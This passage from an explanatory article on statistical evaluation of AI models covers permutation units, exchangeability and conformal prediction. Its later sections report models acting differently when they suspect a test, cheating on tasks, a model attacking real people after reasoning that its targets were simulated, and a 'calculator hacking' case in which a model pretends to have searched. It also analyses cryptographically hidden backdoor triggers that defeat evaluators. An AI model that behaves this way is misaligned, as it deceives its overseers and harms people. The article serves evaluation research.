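Shuffling whole templates can leave very few arrangements. With four templates in each condition there are only 70, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/70, however many variants of them the evaluator runs. If she instead uses all eight templates in both conditions and swaps the condition labels for each template as a whole, there are 2⁸ = 256 arrangements, and the minimum falls to 1/256.

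The cluster bootstrap doesn't have this limit. It resamples whole templates with replacement to estimate how much the score would vary, and software such as *evalci* (2026) offers it. But it is approximate, and with few templates it makes the results look too precise. For 100 math problems from ten templates, Qiu found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 51% of the time when the problems were treated as independent, and 85% of the time with the cluster bootstrap. For 40 programming tasks from two projects, the cluster bootstrap intervals contained the true score 53% of the time. With a single project they never did, because every resample was identical. *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for a related method, and warns that with 11 to 20 groups a nominal 5% test has a false-positive rate of 8% to 12%.

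Qiu suggests estimating the correlation from other data, such as earlier systems' results on the same benchmark, and widening the intervals to match. On the concentrated samples, this raised coverage to between 93% and 98% for average accuracy. But the evaluator has to assume that the new system resembles the earlier ones. The correction also worked less well for estimates of the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage was as low as 76%.

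### One model or a whole recipe?

The right unit also depends on how far the conclusion should reach. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. If the evaluator draws n questions and runs each of them T times, the variance of the average score is

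σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT),

where σ_b² is the variance between questions and σ_w² the variance between runs of the same question. For a claim about those particular questions, only the second term matters, and more runs can make it as small as she likes. For a claim about similar questions, more runs don't reduce the first term.

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend using as many different questions as possible. If the variance between questions (σ_b²) is five times the variance between runs of the same question (σ_w²), 100 questions with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten questions with 40 runs each. They also give a formula for the standard error that treats all runs as independent. With 64 runs per question and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same question, this formula gives a standard error that is too small by a factor of √(1 + 63 × 0.5) = 5.7 for a claim about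 new questions.

Claims about how a model was made need an even larger unit. Suppose a developer trains one model with a new safety recipe and one with the old recipe, and compares a million outputs from each. She can show that the two models differ, but two models trained with the same recipe would differ too, because training involves chance. Fixing the random seed doesn't fully solve this. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites studies in which differences in low-level computation during training changed the results about as much as a new seed did.

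For a claim about the recipe, the developer has to shuffle whole training runs:

| Training runs per recipe | Possible assignments | Smallest one-sided p-value | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

To get a significant result at the 5% level, she needs at least three runs of each recipe for a one-sided test and four for a two-sided test. Good power may take many more. Suppose the harm rate across runs of the same recipe follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the new recipe lowers the average by 4 points. With three runs of each recipe, the one-sided test detects the improvement about 62% of the time. If the improvement is only 2 points, the test detects it 26% of the time, and the usual large-sample formula gives about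 13 runs per recipe for 80% power.

This is practical for brief fine-tuning but not for training a frontier model from scratch. If all the fine-tuning runs start from the same base model, the result applies only to using the recipe on that model.

A claim about language models in general is even harder to support, because nobody draws models at random from a population. Developers train them on similar text, and many are variants of the same base model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared small models' errors on questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. The average errors of two models on the same questions had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.60 to 0.69 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Getting the same result from 15 models is therefore weaker evidence than 15 independent confirmations, and a study of a few models mostly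 supports claims about those models.

### Choosing the unit

The evaluator should shuffle the unit that someone independently drew or randomly assigned:

| What the evaluator drew or assigned | What to shuffle |
|---|---|
| Prompts from a large pool, each answered ten times | Prompts, each with all its answers |
| Scenario templates, each with ten variants | Templates |
| A warning, by lot, among the variants of each template | Variants, within their template |
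| Series of agent runs, each series on a fresh server | Whole series |
| Independent training runs | Training runs |

Whether a model's outputs are too dependent to be shuffled depends on how the problems were sampled as well as on how correlated the outputs are. Qiu divided the MATH-500 problems into 35 groups by subject and difficulty, with a correlation of about 0.40 within groups. Intervals that assumed independence contained the true score 58% of the time when each sample consisted of all the problems from 12 of the groups, and 99% of the time when every sample had the same mix of groups.

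Sometimes the evaluator draws one kind of unit and assigns the treatment to another. In the warning experiment, she drew templates but assigned the warning to variants. Reshuffling the warning among the variants within each template tests whether it had any effect on these templates. If the effect varies between templates and she wants to know its average on new ones, she should compute the difference between variants with and without the warning for each template, then flip the signs of those differences. This test is approximately valid for the average effect if she drew many templates independently.

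### What published evaluations report

Many evaluations don't choose a unit to shuffle. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks between 2018 and 2024, and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. None of the nine public disclosures that Kaur reviewed described the dependence between outputs. Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the public documentation of ten agent evaluations and found that it stated whether the environment was reset more often than it explained why each run could count as a separate trial.

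None of these reviews counts how often evaluators who do run a test choose the right unit. To let readers check, an evaluator can report how many units she drew, how many outputs came from each, and how strongly outputs from the same unit were correlated. *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (2026), which is about overlapping segments of sensor recordings, recommends stating the highest independent unit with every p-value. For 500 outputs from 50 templates, that unit is the template.

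## Does a guarantee earned in testing hold in deployment?

Even an evaluator who shuffles the right unit gets an error rate only for cases like the ones she tested. To extend it to a deployed model, she has to assume that the test cases and future cases are exchangeable. That depends on how the model responds to the cases, not on whether they look alike to people. Two coding tasks may seem equivalent to her, yet the model responds to them differently because only one comes with a real user's untidy files. Requests in Finnish and English look different, but this causes no problem if the model's scores on both follow the same distribution.

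Exchangeability can fail in two ways. The inputs may change, for example when a product attracts new users who ask about other things. The model may also respond differently to the same input because its context has changed, for example through messages from other AI agents or signs that it is being tested. Changes in the inputs are much easier to correct for than changes in how the model responds.

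### When only the inputs change

The filter in an earlier example blocked 8% of harmless English requests and 48% of harmless requests in other languages. It met its 10% limit because only 5% of the harmless requests were in other languages. If that share grows to half, the false-alarm rate rises to 28%, although the filter treats each request as before. Statisticians call this change in the mix of inputs covariate shift.

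Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, discuss the standard repair, which Tibshirani and colleagues published in 2019. Each calibration case gets a weight equal to a likelihood ratio:

w(x) = (probability of x in use) / (probability of x in the calibration data).

The p-value then adds up weights instead of counting cases:

p = (weight of the new case + weight of the calibration cases that score at least as high) / (weight of the new case + weight of all calibration cases).

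If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. In the example, each English request gets a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and each request in another language gets 0.5/0.05, or 10. With 95 English requests and 5 others in the calibration set, each group's weights add up to 50, which matches the even split in the new traffic.

Weighting makes the result less precise. These 100 weighted requests carry about as much information as 19 unweighted ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². A new request in another language can't get a p-value below 10/110, or 9.1%, so a filter with a 5% limit could never block such a request.

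The weights also have to be right. A developer can easily count languages but rarely knows how common every relevant kind of request will be, and no weight can correct for a kind missing from the calibration data. The method also assumes that the model responds to each request as it did during calibration.

### The same question with different company

Hu and Su's experiment breaks that last assumption. They gave four open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks. The models first answered alone, and Hu and Su set a threshold so that the prediction sets contained the correct answer 90% of the time. Then the models saw the same questions with an invented conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer, and the sets contained the correct answer only 74% of the time. When the invented peers disagreed with each other or were all correct,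 the figure was about 94%.

This happened because the models moved probability from the correct answer to the one their peers preferred. An answer stays in the set if the model gives it at least the threshold probability, which was about 0.0004 here, so the models had come to give many correct answers almost no probability.

Hu and Su account for the loss by counting the questions for which the correct answer crossed the threshold for inclusion in the set. In one of their three runs, coverage was 90.1% when the models answered alone. Under pressure, the correct answer dropped out of the set for 19.8% of all questions and entered it for 3.2%, which gives the coverage they measured, 90.1 − 19.8 + 3.2 = 73.5%.

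The loss was larger for questions the models were unsure about. Hu and Su also averaged the four models' probabilities into a single predictor, whose overall coverage fell from 90% to 76%. For the tenth of the questions whose correct answers had been just above the threshold, and so had the least room to fall, coverage fell from 87% to 47%. A developer who monitors only overall coverage would miss this larger drop.

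Models' confidence when answering alone didn't predict which ones would resist pressure. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B started with nearly the same average probability for the correct answer, about 0.75. Under pressure, that probability fell by 0.75 for Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.15 for Gemma-2-9B. With a separate threshold for each model, coverage dropped to 61% for Qwen2.5-7B but stayed at 90% for Gemma-2-9B. Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model, was the most confident, and its coverage dropped to 63%.

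Such errors can lead to wrong actions if a system acts on its own when the prediction set contains one answer and asks a person otherwise. On questions where the peers had turned the averaged predictor from right to wrong, such a system acted on the wrong answer 12% of the time. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 71%.

Weighting doesn't help, because the questions are the same in both conditions, so every weight is 1. Counting the peers' messages as part of the input would turn the problem into covariate shift. But the developer would then need to know how often each conversation occurs in use, and an attacker who writes the messages can change them at any time.

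Recalibrating on answers given under pressure restores coverage to 90% overall and 84% in the low-confidence group by enlarging the sets from an average of 2.4 of the four options to 3.1. The system then acts on its own for only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% without pressure and with the original threshold. A developer who can't tell which questions come with pressure has to choose between a guarantee that may fail and a system that nearly always asks for help.

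### When the test changes the behavior

Evaluation awareness can break exchangeability in the same way. The model responds differently to the same task because it classifies the situation as a test.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the resulting gap as

ED = P_T − P_D,

where P_T is the average rate of some behavior when tasks come in test-like contexts, and P_D is the rate when the same tasks come in contexts like ordinary use. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of test cases, and a developer claims that it will do so in at most 10% of cases in use. If the gap is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%. More tests would only make the 5% more precise.

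They also prove that an evaluator can't detect the gap from a score averaged over both kinds of context. Suppose one model always shows the behavior in test-like contexts and never in ordinary ones, while another shows it half the time in both. If half of the cases come from each kind of context, both models score 50%, so the evaluator has to report the two rates separately.

If an evaluator randomly assigns the contexts to tasks, a randomization test can detect a gap between the contexts, but it covers only the cues she varied. If the model recognizes both versions as tests, she may find no difference and still be wrong about deployment.

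A small experiment suggests that such gaps now exist in leading models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. An explicit announcement is also a much stronger cue than most tests contain.

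Telling a model that a situation is real doesn't recreate deployment. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to 35 open models, which complied with 18.0% of them on average. Adding that a grader would assess the response lowered that rate by 4.8 percentage points. Adding instead that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8 points. Comparing only the two altered prompts would have shown almost no difference, even though both rates were well below the original.

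### How often do models suspect a test?

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for sabotage by models working as research assistants in a simulated AI company. They also counted how often the models mentioned that they might be in a test. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%.

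Another model ran the tests, and it could rewind a conversation and try a different approach if the tested model became suspicious. Counting only the final version of each conversation would therefore understate suspicion, so Souly and colleagues also report averages over all versions.

They separate suspicion caused by the environment, such as implausible tool outputs, from suspicion caused by the task. To isolate the first, they took ordinary coding tasks from their own staff's use of Claude and reran them in the simulated environment. They then asked models which of two records came from a test. The best model was right only 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. But the models could tell the difference on the sabotage tasks, often because the situations were unusually sensitive and high-stakes.

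Souly and colleagues point out that a sensitive task would probably make the model just as suspicious in real use. If so, the test may still represent how the model handles that task. Exchangeability fails when the model is more suspicious in tests than it would be on the same tasks in real use, and behaves differently as a result.

More recent models mention tests far more often. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure is directly comparable with the earlier ones only if the scenarios and counting rules were the same, but it leaves few cases in which the model showed no suspicion. Keeping only those cases wouldn't fix the problem, because they may involve milder tasks, and the model may have suspected a test without mentioning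 it.

How often a model suspects it is being tested doesn't show how much the suspicion changes its behavior. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 reports that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the model would have behaved without that awareness. Nayan and colleagues' results support this criticism. They compared several measures of how models recognize tests, change their behavior and respond to interventions on their internals, and only one of the 15 correlations between these measures was significant. The models were small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters.

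Models can also make the opposite mistake and take a real situation for a test. During a cybersecurity test at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An evaluator therefore shouldn't dismiss bad behavior because the model thought it was in a test, since it may think the same in deployment.

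### A trigger that tests rarely contain

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyzes the worst case for an evaluator who sees only a model's outputs. It compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on inputs containing a trigger. The trigger appears in a share ε of test inputs and a larger share δ of inputs in deployment. On those inputs, the unsafe model causes L more harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, so its average harm in deployment is higher by δL.

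The evaluator draws m test inputs at random. With probability (1 − ε)^m, none of them contains the trigger, and the results then look the same for both models. Whatever level of harm she infers from such results, her errors for the two models add up to at least δL, so they average at least δL/2. For at least one of the models, her expected error is therefore at least

(δL/2)(1 − ε)^m.

(Srivastava's proof takes a less precise step and gets half of this.)

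Suppose the trigger appears in one in 1,000 test inputs and half of deployment inputs, and L is 1. With 100 test inputs, the expected error for one of the models is at least 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. A tester would need about 3,000 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger even once.

The result is much weaker against an evaluator who chooses each input after seeing the earlier answers. To stop her from searching strategically, Srivastava scatters the trigger at random over a share ε of all possible inputs, so each new input she tries has the same chance of containing it. This also makes the trigger rare in deployment, on average. The bound becomes (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is less than 0.00025 when ε is 1 in 1,000.

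Srivastava uses cryptography to make the trigger common in deployment but impossible to find in testing. Every real input carries a kind of secret signature that only the deployment environment can produce, and the unsafe model misbehaves when the signature is valid. An evaluator with realistic computing power can't forge a signature, so she never sees the bad behavior.

By contrast, ordinary signs of deployment, such as real users, long conversations and untidy files, are hard to invent but easy to copy. Even in the cryptographic case, an evaluator who gets hold of one real input can send it to the model again and trigger the behavior. The argument therefore shows that evaluators can learn little from test inputs that lack the features of real use, which is a good reason to draw inputs from real use.

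Srivastava also proposes looking for the trigger in the model's internal activity. The proof for this method assumes a random sample of inputs from deployment. Even with a perfect detector, its formula requires about 39,000 inputs for an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. If evaluators can measure the harm on each input, Hoeffding's inequality shows that they need only 738 to estimate the average harm directly with the same error and confidence.

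### Putting a limit on the loss

In the earlier bound for audits of training data, a single distance δ measured how far the scores were from exchangeable. Hu and Su cite a bound by Barber and colleagues from 2023 that works case by case instead. For each calibration case i, imagine swapping it with the new case. Let the distance dᵢ be the largest change this makes in the probability of any event. With n equally weighted calibration cases, the bound is

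coverage ≥ 1 − a − (d₁ + … + dₙ)/(n + 1).

If swapping a calibration case with the new case changes nothing, the calibration case's dᵢ is zero. Suppose a developer has 1,000 calibration cases, 50 from before a software update and 950 that are exchangeable with the new case. Even if the old cases are as different as possible, with dᵢ equal to 1, they lower coverage by at most 50/1,001, or about 5 percentage points. The developer can reduce this loss by giving older cases less weight, as long as she fixes the weights without looking at the scores.

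The bound is less useful if all the calibration cases come from tests and the model treats tests differently from use. Every distance dᵢ may then be large, and reweighting the cases won't help. The developer also can't calculate the distances from test data alone. In Hu and Su's experiment, coverage fell by about 16 points, so the average distance must have been at least that large, but a developer couldn't have learned this from the answers the models gave when answering alone.

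### Recalibrating on live traffic

The developer can instead regularly collect new calibration cases from actual use and reset the threshold. Each new threshold is valid if the next cases are exchangeable with those calibration cases, even if usage changed earlier.

The live cases used for recalibration must be a random sample taken before the system acts on them. Suppose a safety filter blocks 10% of harmless requests, and each week the developer recalibrates it using only the harmless requests that got through. The highest-scoring harmless requests are missing from this sample, so the new threshold is too low. After the first recalibration, the filter also blocks 10% of the remaining 90%, so it lets through 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of harmless requests. After six recalibrations, fewer than half get through, even though each round seems to meet the 10% limit.

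She also has to choose how far back to go. A long window contains more cases but includes older traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that, in data from OpenAI's ChatGPT, the typical variation in a model's misbehavior rates during its time in use was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. They conclude that more recent conversations may give better forecasts. But OpenAI also changed its standing instructions to the models during these periods, so users' behavior may not explain all of the variation.

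### Replaying real conversations

Live data come too late for a decision about release. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, therefore simulate the deployment of a new model:

1. Draw conversations at random from the recent traffic of an earlier model and remove information that identifies the users.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Let the new model write the next reply.
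4. Have another model grade the replies for known kinds of misbehavior and look for new ones.

The share of bad replies is the forecast for the new model. After release, OpenAI can check that forecast by running the same graders on real traffic.

Simulating deployment makes the inputs much more realistic. When prompted to distinguish tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labeled at least 98.9% of cases in each group of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. In OpenAI's alignment evaluations, the same model's outputs expressed suspicion of being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. In the simulated deployment, all three of Williams and colleagues' measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use.

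A factor of 2.6 is a large relative error, but for voiced suspicion the absolute error is less than 0.03 percentage points. A more serious limitation is that GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations from its own deployment. A new model has to continue conversations that contain another model's replies, and it might notice that the replies aren't its own.

Williams and colleagues fixed their simulation's forecasts of GPT-5.4's misbehavior rates in 20 categories before looking at the outcomes. On the nine categories of forbidden content, the simulation did better than forecasts based on deliberately difficult prompts (p = 0.047 on a one-sided sign-flip test). Across all 20 categories, it did not do significantly better than assuming that each rate would stay the same (p = 0.66). It helped most where rates changed. Across several releases, it predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the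 time in categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Williams and colleagues looked for the source of such errors by separating the effect of changed inputs from that of changed responses. They had GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations in the simulation and compared the results with its real replies. Any difference had to come from the environment, such as the way the tools worked. To isolate the effect of the inputs, they also compared simulations based on GPT-5.4's conversations with simulations based on GPT-5.2's. The largest errors came mostly from the environment. If the simulation had copied the environment perfectly,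 the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

So even with almost the right inputs, the model responded differently because its surroundings had changed. This will be harder to fix for agents, whose actions depend on files, websites and other programs. In a further experiment on coding tasks, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' outputs, with access to the original conversation, the code and past outputs. When GPT-5.4 tried to pick out the real record, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, so it could hardly tell them apart. A more capable model might do better.

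### What a random sample of traffic leaves out

Random sampling from real traffic gives every conversation the same chance of being reviewed, whatever users ask and however often the model classifies a conversation as a test. If a developer randomly picks 3,000 of last week's million conversations and reviewers find no harmful replies, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of that week's conversations with harmful replies is 0.1%.

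That still allows about 1,000 harmful conversations in the week, and much rarer failures will usually go unseen. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A sample of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing it. Sampling risky topics more heavily helps only if the developer knows which topics are risky.

The limit also applies only to the traffic she sampled from. OpenAI's main study left out business customers, programmers who use the models through the API, and conversations with attached files. The requests in that traffic may be very different. A new feature can also prompt new kinds of requests, and people who want to misuse a new model may try tricks that nobody tried on the old one.

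When OpenAI's procedure replays a conversation, it tests a single reply, so it can miss harm that builds up as the user and the model react to each other. In early experiments, though, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. The graders can also make mistakes, and they rely partly on the model's written reasoning to detect deception. Monitoring live traffic requires no simulation, but it detects harm only after it has happened.

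Outside evaluators usually can't sample a company's traffic. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations with earlier versions of ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough for a rough estimate of common failures. But no random draw connects WildChat's users with today's, so an evaluator who calculates a p-value or an upper limit from it has to assume the symmetry again.
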